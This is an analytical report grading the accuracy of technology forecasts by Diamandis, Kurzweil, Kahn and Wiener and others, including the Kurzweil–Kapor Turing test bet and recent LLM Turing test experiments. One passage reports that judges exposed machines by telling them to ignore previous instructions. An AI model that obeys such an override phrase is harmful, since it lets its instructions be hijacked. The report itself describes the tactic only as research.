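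Official statistics confirm several of the list's large misses. The International Energy Agency counted just over 17 million electric cars sold in 2024, including plug-in hybrids. They made up a little over a fifth of car sales worldwide and almost half in China. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, so the connectivity prediction would have failed whatever speed it specified. UN Tourism counted a record of about 1.5 billion international arrivals that year, which rules out a decline in travel caused by virtual reality.

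Coal policy moved in the opposite direction. In 2023, India asked its utilities not to retire coal plants before 2030, and in 2024, China started building more coal capacity than in any year since 2015.

Drone flights are harder to count, because nobody records them all. China's aviation regulator logged about 27 million hours of drone flying in 2024. If an average flight lasts ten minutes, that is about 440,000 flights a day in the largest market. Unreported hobby flights would have to be extremely common to bring the world total to 10 million a day.

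### One-cent solar power: nearly right

In April 2021 Saudi Arabia signed a contract for the Shuaibah solar plant at 1.04 US cents per kilowatt-hour, which rounds to one cent. Diamandis had expected the first "one cent" deals by 2024, so he was three years too cautious about solar. But the entry fails the strict test because it says "solar and wind", and the cheapest wind contracts were still above 1.5 cents in 2024.

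The price was possible because panels had become much cheaper, the site is very sunny, and a large plant with a long contract and a state-backed buyer can borrow cheaply. Most solar power costs more, and the International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average for new large plants at about 4.3 cents in 2024. Diamandis had predicted only the first such deals, so a record in one exceptionally good location was enough to fulfil the prediction.

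This entry also had a measured trend behind it. In late 2017, developers had offered to sell Saudi solar power for 1.79 cents. If the lowest price had fallen by 10% a year after that, it would have reached one cent in about five and a half years, in 2023. Anyone who knew that price and assumed a plausible rate of decline could have predicted the date as well as Diamandis did.

The entry on new power stations came close for the same reason. The agency found that 91% of the renewable capacity commissioned in 2024 was cheaper than the cheapest new fossil alternative. But developers mostly build where renewable power is cheap, so that figure isn't directly comparable to 90% of the world, and Diamandis doesn't say whether he means land, countries, people or electricity. His predictions about the effects of cheap power, such as a peak in emissions and the closure of working coal plants, were much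 less accurate because these effects also depend on demand and on governments.

### Quantum supremacy: right, but ten months late

A quantum computer achieves "supremacy" when it does a calculation that no conventional computer can do in a practical time. Google announced in October 2019 that its Sycamore processor had achieved this using 53 quantum bits. Sycamore took 200 seconds to run a random sequence of operations and sample the results, a task that Google estimated would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years.

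Diamandis had predicted that the event would happen by the end of 2018, less than a year ahead. The date matched what people in the field expected. Google's team had hoped to achieve it by the end of 2017, and in March 2018 it presented a 72-bit processor that it thought might succeed. But extra quantum bits help only if each operation has a very low error rate, and the team eventually succeeded with a smaller chip. The project already had money, staff and a working design, and its delay was an ordinary engineering one.

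It is less clear whether the achievement fully matched the prediction. IBM replied that a supercomputer could do the same calculation in two and a half days, and within a few years researchers using better methods had done it on conventional hardware in hours. Diamandis had predicted a computation that "can't be simulated with classical supercomputers", and this one could be. But he also wrote that such a demonstration "is announced", and Google did announce one. The lenient mark relies on that wording and on later experiments that are harder to simulate.

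Diamandis allowed two years between this milestone and the predicted discovery of a catalyst, but the milestone implied little about usefulness. Sampling random operations has almost no practical value. Finding a catalyst requires long calculations with few errors, and in 2020 the best quantum processors could handle only chemistry problems that ordinary computers had already solved.

### Driverless cars: working, but rare

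Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The technology therefore worked in one place two years before Diamandis expected it to be legal everywhere in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the public could use Waymo in 14 cities by September 2026. State law largely decides whether a car may drive without a person in it, and New York still required a person at the wheel when Waymo began testing there in 2025.

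Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, with a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Uber handles more than a million passenger trips an hour, so it took about half an hour to match Waymo's weekly total.

A tenfold rise in 22 months means doubling about every six and a half months. At that rate, Waymo would match Uber's present volume in about four and a half years, near the end of 2030. But that rate may not continue. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, notes that this followed a sluggish summer.

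Adoption has been slow partly because a driverless taxi company expands one area at a time. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in parts of five urban areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Each new area has its own roads, weather and local officials. Growth also exposes problems that a small trial might miss. Federal agencies are investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials have complained about stalled cars that police or firefighters had to deal with.

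The end of car ownership by 2026 was never realistic. Americans bought roughly 125 million new cars and light trucks in the eight years after 2018, and have about 280 million vehicles on the road. Even if every new one had been driverless from the day Diamandis published his list, most vehicles would still have needed a driver.

The date could have been physically possible if each shared driverless taxi had replaced ten private cars. In that case 28 million taxis, or about two years of American car sales, would have been enough. But manufacturers would also have had to be ready to build driverless cars by the million in the early 2020s, and most households would have had to agree to give up their own cars.

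Diamandis's predictions on this subject are also inconsistent. In the 2026 entry, autonomous cars "dominate our roadways", but in the 2028 entry, autonomous electric vehicles account for only half of the miles driven in large city centres. The two entries may have come from contributors with different views, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

### Air taxis: still a year away

Air taxis have had even less success than driverless cars. The usual design is an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that nobody bought a ticket for an eVTOL air taxi in 2026. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has not granted any eVTOL a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design.

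Diamandis expected flying cars to be operating in a few cities by 2020. Uber's air-taxi division planned demonstration flights that year but no commercial service until 2023, and Diamandis or a contributor may have mistaken the date of the demonstrations for the start of operations. According to AIN, Joby Aviation bought the division in 2021 and aimed for 2024, and manufacturers then moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that in November 2026 Joby and its rival Archer postponed their first American passenger flights to 2027.

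Joby's certification has five stages. By the end of October 2026, the company had finished 83% of its work on the fourth stage and the FAA had finished 78% of its own, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026). Some tests for the final stage were also under way. It is hard to predict a completion date from these percentages, because a failed test may require Joby to redesign a part and test it again.

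A service needs an approved aircraft, an approved operator, landing sites and permission to charge passengers, and any one of these can delay the rest. Dubai and the Chinese city of Hefei are held up by different requirements.

In January 2026 Dubai's transport authority promised commercial air taxi flights by the end of the year (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Dubai air taxis to begin commercial flights by year-end, Transport Authority says*). By November it had two certified landing sites, enough for a first route, but still lacked Joby's aircraft and some operating approvals (Browning, 2026, *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*). The authority now plans to start in the first half of 2027 with two aircraft (Christou, 2026, *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*).

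The Chinese manufacturer EHang has certificates for the design, production and airworthiness of its pilotless EH216-S aircraft, and its operators in Guangzhou and Hefei have operating certificates. When the regulator issued the operating certificates in 2025, it declared that China had entered the commercial stage of pilotless passenger flight, according to Xinhua's *China issues 1st batch of passenger drone operation certificates* (2025). A grader who relied on that announcement would have marked flying cars as launched.

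More than a year later, the public could book trial flights at the Hefei site, but the operator still had no permission to sell tickets. EHang attributes the delay to greater official caution about all low-altitude flying after a piloted light sport aircraft crashed in June 2026, although the company had no connection with the accident (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, a Chinese business report). EHang (2026) reports 17 months of safe trial operations at the two sites, and the 2020 entry gets its lenient half mark for those flights.

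The 2026 entry was far more ambitious. Diamandis expected 100,000 people to commute by air every day in each of Los Angeles, Tokyo, São Paulo and London. That is 200,000 trips a day in each city. If every aircraft had four passenger seats, all full, those trips would take 50,000 flights, or about 52 take-offs a minute over a sixteen-hour day.

Joby had 17 aircraft in production in the autumn of 2026. Its Blade business, which relies largely on conventional helicopters, carried just over 44,000 passengers in the third quarter, or about 480 a day. The Brazilian manufacturer Eve doesn't expect to fly its first certification-standard aircraft until the second half of 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Eve's Air Taxi Clears 91% of Test Points* (2026). If every manufacturer had been certified in 2020, the industry would have had a few years to build thousands of aircraft and hundreds of landing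 sites, and to persuade residents to accept the noise.

### A peak in emissions that nobody could yet confirm

Diamandis predicted that carbon emissions would have "unambiguously peaked worldwide" by 2024, but they hadn't. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) reports a projected 1.1% rise in fossil emissions for that year, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes. CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025) gives the uncertainty range as a rise of 0.2% to 2.2%.

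The next annual report, CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), looked more promising. It projects a fall in emissions of 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but the range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not have fallen at all. If a grader also counts emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes, as the term "carbon emissions" allows, the total is projected to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

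In We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the study, attributes about half of the decline to the conflict in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised the price of oil. He doesn't rule out a rebound in 2027. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) recounts that earlier falls, including those of 1974, 1981, 1992 and 2009, all reversed.

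The other half reflects a real change, and Diamandis was right about its direction. In 2026, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles prevented about two-thirds of the growth in emissions that rising demand would have caused. For emissions to fall steadily, clean energy has to cover all the growth in demand and also replace existing fuel use.

The word "unambiguously" made the 2024 deadline even harder to meet. We Demain reports that researchers would need five years of data to confirm a peak in China. If the same standard applied to the whole world, emissions would have had to peak around 2019, about a year after Diamandis published his prediction, for anyone to be sure by 2024.

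### Screaming at Alexa: too vague to score

In the second entry for 2018, "Emotion AI" becomes embedded in conversational interfaces, it becomes socially acceptable to "scream angrily at Alexa", and Alexa "might respond" that the shouting hurt her feelings.

On one reading, this prediction was true before Diamandis wrote it. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, which launched in China in 2014, estimated users' moods from their messages and adjusted its replies. On another, it came true late, because Amazon didn't announce until September 2019 that Alexa would learn to detect frustration in a user's voice. Most people would still be embarrassed if a guest heard them screaming at a smart speaker, so a stricter reader could say the prediction has never come true.

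No fact about 2018 would settle which reading is right. The prediction sets no threshold for "embedded", and nobody was measuring whether shouting at a machine was acceptable. The "might" in Alexa's reply, like Clarke's "may", means that part of the prediction can't turn out false. The parts are also in tension, since an assistant that objects to being screamed at suggests that screaming at it isn't acceptable.

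A testable version of the entry would read, "By 31 December 2018, at least one of the three best-selling voice assistants in the United States will change its replies when it detects anger in a user's voice." That prediction would probably have been false, but readers would have learned something from it.

### What falls due from 2028 to 2038

The other 23 entries cover six more dates. The table separates the entries that measurements or public records could settle from those whose wording is too open to interpretation.

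| Date | Measurement or public records could settle | Mostly a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Building solar and wind is cheaper than running coal and gas in over half the world; solar and wind are nearly all new generation; oil demand has peaked; autonomous electric vehicles drive half the miles in large city centres | Robots have "real relationships" with people |
| 2030 | Longevity escape velocity for the wealthiest; agencies confirm decrypting old messages; emissions fall faster each year and countries sign a zero-carbon plan; several oil giants go bankrupt; energy poverty falls by more than half from 2017 | AI matches people in every area; AI is a creative partner in nearly every field |
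| 2032 | Nanorobots extend the immune system in humans; most professionals have brain modifications; robots eliminate all manual labour | Robots that people control from afar become popular |
| 2034 | None as worded | Brain–cloud links are "significant" and "reliable"; AI makes new kinds of science possible; "many" grand challenges are solved; robots become full companions |
| 2036 | Longevity treatments are routine, insured and add 30–40 years to the average lifespan | "Smart cities" appear at scale |
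| 2038 | None | Everyday life is "unrecognizable" |

Diamandis commits himself less often to checkable predictions as the dates get further away. A grader could use records or measurements to check 12 of the 16 entries for 2028 to 2032, but only one of the seven after that.

Even the measurable entries need some decisions in advance. Energy poverty is fairly simple to measure if it means living without electricity. About 840 million people had none in 2017, so the number must fall below 420 million by 2030. It was still around 666 million in 2023. A less obvious decision is whether the entry on city-centre miles includes those driven without a passenger. Hubbard reports that these make up nearly half of Waymo's miles in California. If they count, empty driving could account for part of any progress towards Diamandis's target.

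The 2030 entry on AI combines two standards. Diamandis writes that passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, means matching or exceeding human intelligence "in every area". A machine could pass the test without matching human intelligence in every area, so a grader would have to choose which standard to apply.

By 2036 a grader could check whether insurers cover the treatments, but not whether the treatments add the promised 30 to 40 years of life. A seventy-year-old treated in 2036 who would otherwise die at 85 would, with 35 extra years, die in 2086.

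## How accurate have Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions been?

Ray Kurzweil puts the accuracy of his predictions at 86%, and Peter Diamandis has repeated the figure. It comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), in which Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his own book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He called 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups, 127 predictions in total, make up the 86%. Outside graders have put his accuracy between 7% and 42%.

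### How Kurzweil counted

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a year or two of 2009. He thought this fair because the book dated its predictions by decade. For example, he had predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) by 2009, and he defended the prediction by pointing out that IBM was building such a machine for 2012.

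The allowance for lateness adds only eight percentage points, since the 115 fully correct predictions already make up 78%. The rest of the gap between Kurzweil and his graders comes mostly from how he read his own sentences:

- He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, and his evidence included a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.
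- He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. He marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. But when he described how different things had been in the 1990s, he mentioned only laptops, so he used a narrow meaning for the starting point and a broad one for the result.
- He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk, and added that multi-core chips would soon take the total past twelve.
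- He insisted that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" in 2009. In the same passage he cited a forecast that one leading type would have 6% of the chip market by 2015.

The total also depends on how Kurzweil divided up the text. Earlier in 2010, he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reports this score in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

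### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized the first large independent grading. In his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated 172 statements about 2009 from the same book on a five-point scale. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

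These figures are less precise than they look. Most of the nine volunteers rated only some of the statements, so an average statement got only a few ratings. Armstrong also split single sentences into statements that were rated separately. For example, Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the only bold claim, about intelligent roads, false and the claim about local roads true, which gave Kurzweil a 50% hit rate for that sentence.

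In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong (2020) had 34 volunteers rate 105 statements. Of their 3,078 ratings, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false" (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). The result was worse than for 2009, which is not surprising because errors usually grow with the length of the forecast. Armstrong thought most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been much worse, but nobody had collected a set for comparison.

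Dan Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure. He found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Adding three debatable entries as correct would make it 7 of 62, or 11%. The list paraphrases the predictions and sometimes omits a qualification. Luu also found that the correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that no global economic collapse would occur by 2019.

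| Grader | Predictions | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86%, or 78% without near misses |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42%, including "weakly true" |
| The second volunteer group | The same statements | 30%, including "weakly true" |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24%, or 12% without "weakly true" |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

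Luu objected to adding up all the ratings for 2019 because volunteers could skip statements. He averaged the ratings for each statement instead, and only 3 of the 105 averages were closer to "true" than to "weakly true". But averaging pulls statements away from both ends of the scale. By the same method, only 32 statements (30%) are "false", compared with 52% of the individual ratings, so his 3% can't simply replace the 12%.

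### Three disputed predictions

Kurzweil predicted computers with high-resolution screens, ranging in size from a ring, pin or credit card up to a thin book. He marked this essentially correct, citing wrist computers and a music player not much larger than a credit card. Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed. They agree reasonably well about what was on sale, but Kurzweil accepts a near match to the description, while Luu requires every item in it.

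Kurzweil predicted displays in eyeglasses that project images directly onto the eyes. He argued that a few military and industrial products made the prediction correct, because he had never said that such displays would be common. Luu replied that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. The prediction was therefore already true when Kurzweil made it if a few specialized users are enough, and false in 2009 if it requires ordinary people to wear the displays.

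Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use phones to translate speech by 2009. Several apps went on sale that year, and one became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch. He conceded that people could argue about the word "common". Luu graded an earlier version of the prediction, from Kurzweil's 1990 book, and judged that the technology was basically hopeless in 2010. The dispute is partly about quality, since an app can sell well and still translate badly.

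Fuller criteria for judging the predictions would have prevented all three disputes. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier and smaller review, Armstrong observes that Kurzweil interprets nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Armstrong couldn't tell whether Kurzweil was twisting the predictions, misremembering them in hindsight, or accurately reporting what he had meant but failed to write.

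The volunteers may have made the opposite mistake, marking predictions false because they had never heard of the niche products that fulfilled them. Kurzweil knows the market for new gadgets much better than most people. This could explain some of the gap on eyeglass displays, but a computer carried in a jacket pocket isn't embedded in the jacket, however well the grader knows the market.

### What he got right and wrong

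Kurzweil did best on portable and networked computing. He was right that people would mainly use portable computers by 2009 and that these would be much lighter. In his 1990 book he predicted that portable computers would give people access to international networks of libraries and databases early in the 21st century. The number of people with internet access grew from about 2 million in 1990 to 124 million by 2000. Rennie points out that the idea was hardly original, because the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil still deserves credit for expecting such networks to spread worldwide when American newspapers were calling the electronic society an illusion. He also expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

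Kurzweil's least accurate predictions were about virtual reality, nanotechnology and lifespan. The volunteers who rated his predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five, all of which they rated false, and Armstrong attributed much of the poor result to virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected convincing virtual touch and a life expectancy above one hundred by 2019. He had also expected computer circuits to be built largely from lattices of carbon nanotubes, but manufacturers still make chips from silicon.

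Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns helps explain the pattern. It is based on the falling price of computation, which leads fairly directly to lighter laptops and cheaper connections. Headsets also need good optics, a comfortable weight and a reason to wear them. Extending life requires treatments that work in people, and trials of those can take decades.

In 2020 a reader of Armstrong's first grading noted that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, including speech recognition, live captions and the wide use of neural networks. The reader doubted that anyone extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of 1999 would have predicted these advances. Kurzweil's general confidence in computing led him to better software predictions than a careful study of those programs might have.

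### Predictions that came true late

Several predictions that failed in 2019 have since come true, at least in part. Kurzweil expected people to talk with computerized assistants with their own personalities, and some people to form deep relationships with them. He also expected computers to produce their own art and music. Between 2022 and 2024, AI companies released systems that could do most of this. Some details are still wrong. For example, he wrote that speech and gestures would replace keyboards, but most people still type.

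If conversation with machines arrived in about 2023, it came four years later than Kurzweil predicted, an error of 20% on a twenty-year horizon. A time window of ±30% would count the prediction as a success, but scoring by exact date gives it zero, the same score as the prediction about nanotube circuits.

But a grader who accepts any delay will be too generous. Armstrong notes that many of the predictions are of the type "once true, always true", so Kurzweil's score should rise for as long as technology advances. Under this grading, the same predictions without deadlines would score at least as well. It is better to set a maximum delay in advance and record how late each prediction was.

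Some predictions can also come true for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely were false in 2019. The pandemic made them true for many people a few months later. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person.

Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his own projects to suit the world in which he would finish them. For that purpose, four years is a serious error. Rennie makes the same point about anyone who had started a business in the 1990s that depended on widespread speech translation.

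Readers of Armstrong's results wondered whether one correction would fix all of Kurzweil's dates. So far, neither adding ten years nor doubling the time he allowed fits well, because conversation with computers arrived only a little late, while household robots and virtual touch are still far from what he described. If everything arrives ten years late, his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true in 2029, and his 2005 prediction of a singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. Doubling the time changes those dates to 2039 and 2085.

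### The dates still open

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his two main predictions, that AI will reach human intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with it by 2045. Keeping the same dates makes him easier to grade than a forecaster who keeps revising. However, in interviews about the book he said that AI might need a few more years after 2029 to surpass the best people at a few skills, such as writing outstanding screenplays. Grading the 2029 prediction would require knowing how many such exceptions he permits.

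Between those dates he expects longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. Suppose a woman can expect to live 30 more years at current death rates. If progress adds 0.2 years to her life expectancy each year, her remaining time shrinks by only 0.8 years per year, so she can expect to live 37.5 more years. If it adds half a year, she can expect 60. If it adds a full year, her expected remaining life never gets shorter, although she could still die in an accident.

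Reaching that point would require death rates at each age to fall by about 8% every year. That would offset the effect of aging, since an adult's yearly risk of dying rises by about 9% a year, doubling roughly every eight years. In rich countries, death rates at each age have typically fallen by only 1–2% a year. American life expectancy at birth rose by about two years between 2000 and 2024.

Kurzweil has moved his date for when life expectancy will grow by more than a year every year, unlike his other dates. In 2001 he wrote that it was growing by almost half a year every year and would reach that rate "within ten years", or by about 2011. Luu found that it was actually growing at the time by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil was giving a date of around 2029, and at MIT in October 2025 he said roughly 2032, so the date has moved back about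 21 years in the 24 years since his 2001 prediction. He now says that the people who are most diligent about their health will benefit first, so national statistics might not show whether he was right even in 2032.

The 2045 date will be the hardest to grade. Kurzweil originally based it on the year when newly made computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In a 2024 interview with the *Observer*, he said instead that intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045, which is a different multiple and possibly a different quantity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* also points out that the original calculation counts the computing power made in a single year when it should count all the computers in use. If production doubles every year, everything ever made adds up to twice the latest year's output, so the correction would bring the date forward by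 only about a year.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

One of Kurzweil's predictions has a full set of rules. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

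Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. The computer must then pass two tests:

1. At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

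Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, giving it a median of 3. If the three people have medians of 4, 2 and 1, the computer beats two of them and passes the ranking test.

Kapor and Kurzweil, or their representatives, sit on a committee with a neutral third member, which chooses the judges and settles the details. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass, and the committee's decision on that could decide the bet. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be as likely as any of the people to finish in the top two, and ties count in its favour. It would therefore have a better than even chance of passing the ranking test in one trial, but it could easily fail one of three.

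### Have computers already passed?

In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, did not treat the bet as settled, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

The evidence is much stronger now. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

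In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen then used a harder design, in which a judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and decides which is human. They analysed 1,023 games. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% with the same instructions. Without the persona, the two models won only 36% and 38%, respectively. The bet's rules would probably allow a persona written by a person, because they define a computer to include its software.

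Judges seem less likely to mistake a machine for a human in longer conversations, though the evidence is limited. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a follow-up with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, in which judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, down from 73% in the earlier five-minute chats. The model and the participants had also changed, so the longer chats may not explain the drop. In a separate experiment with GPT-4 and no time limit, all but one participant identified the machine.

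None of these experiments meets the terms of the bet:

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 2 hours per candidate | Up to 5 minutes with both at once |
| Judges | 3, chosen by the committee | Students and paid online participants |
| People to compare | 3 | 1 |
| To pass | Fool 2 of 3 judges and match or outrank 2 of the 3 people | Judges do no better than chance at finding the person |

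The choice of judges could matter as much as the length of the interviews. In the 2025 experiment, judges made small talk in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. A committee that includes Kapor's side could choose judges who know these methods, and two hours would give the judges time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

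Results in other settings are mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, but only 36 people completed the experiment. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken conversations, listeners judged no system to be human more than 38% of the time, compared with 70–87% for real speakers. Kurzweil's bet uses only text, so a robotic voice wouldn't make him lose it.

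The Turing test's familiar five-minute limit comes from a prediction Turing made in 1950. He wrote that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this prediction was separate from his criterion for passing the test. GPT-4 fulfilled the prediction in 2024, about 24 years later than Turing expected.

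A machine can also fail the test if its answers show more knowledge than a person would have. Judges in the 2025 experiment were more often right when they based their verdict on what a witness didn't know. A program that outperformed people at most work could therefore lose the bet for Kurzweil if its answers showed too much knowledge.

Forecasters still expect Kurzweil to win his bet on the Turing test. In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question about the bet, together gave him an 85% chance. On a similar question about a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges, the median forecast was May 2029, only months before the bet's deadline.

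In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, an AI character named Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but argues that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor's side expects such a machine to take centuries, if it comes at all.

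## How accurate have other long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers have graded several larger collections of technology forecasts, most of them by many authors. The share of forecasts judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. The studies don't establish a typical hit rate, because the forecasts differ in age, subject and boldness, and the graders defined success differently. The findings are more consistent about which kinds of forecast tend to fail.

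### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, though even the newest were 36 years old by 1976. Counting only predictions that had already come true would have given a lower figure.

Surprisingly, accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. This weakens the case for compiling lists by asking specialists, though specialists may have attempted harder predictions, and a plain count of successes doesn't account for difficulty.

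Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, even though most things stay the same from one year to the next. People seldom write that something will stay the same unless others expect it to change, so the predictions of no change probably concerned doubtful cases.

Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Someone in 1900 could have foreseen cheap cars by thinking about engines and factories. Foreseeing suburbs and traffic jams would also have required guessing how millions of car owners would choose to live. Diamandis's list likewise did better on the price of solar power than on the effects of cheap solar power.

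### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener considered the hundred innovations listed in *The Year 2000* (1967) "very likely" in the last third of the century. In Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, eight experts from industry and universities graded all of them, working independently. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes their five-point scale:

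1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average mark was 2 or lower. The experts gave the best marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business computing, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. They gave the worst marks to those of human hibernation, inexpensive missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power generation.

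The scale mixes two questions, whether the innovation arrived and how impressive the forecast was. Suppose one expert marks a forecast "Bingo", five mark it "Okay" and two mark it "Not Yet". Six of the eight think it came true, but the average is 2.125, so the forecast fails. If one of the five had been impressed enough to say "Bingo", the average would have been exactly 2 and the forecast would have passed. The experts differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had arrived, and disagreed most about loosely worded items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

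Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of their hundred innovations one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Read literally, this means they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, about twice as many as did. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions. When they said they were 90% sure, they were typically right 70–80% of the time.

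On the alternative reading, Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had "a great likelihood" of arriving, which might mean a probability of 65–90% each. This makes their error smaller but doesn't remove it. At the bottom of both ranges, with 90 innovations at 65% each, they should still have expected about 59 successes, even if the other ten all failed.

Muehlhauser prefers the literal reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every innovation on the main list was more likely than everything on the second, each must have had a probability above 83%. But Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole, in which case the two ranges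 could overlap. They also said that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list headed "very likely".

### Japan's national surveys

Roughly every five years since 1971, Japan's government has used a two-round Delphi survey to ask experts about the next thirty years of science and technology. The first survey had 644 topics and about 2,500 replies, and by 1992 there were 1,149 topics. Expert panels later graded the 4,320 topics from the first five surveys as fully, partly or not realized, and judged about 70% to be at least partly realized (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

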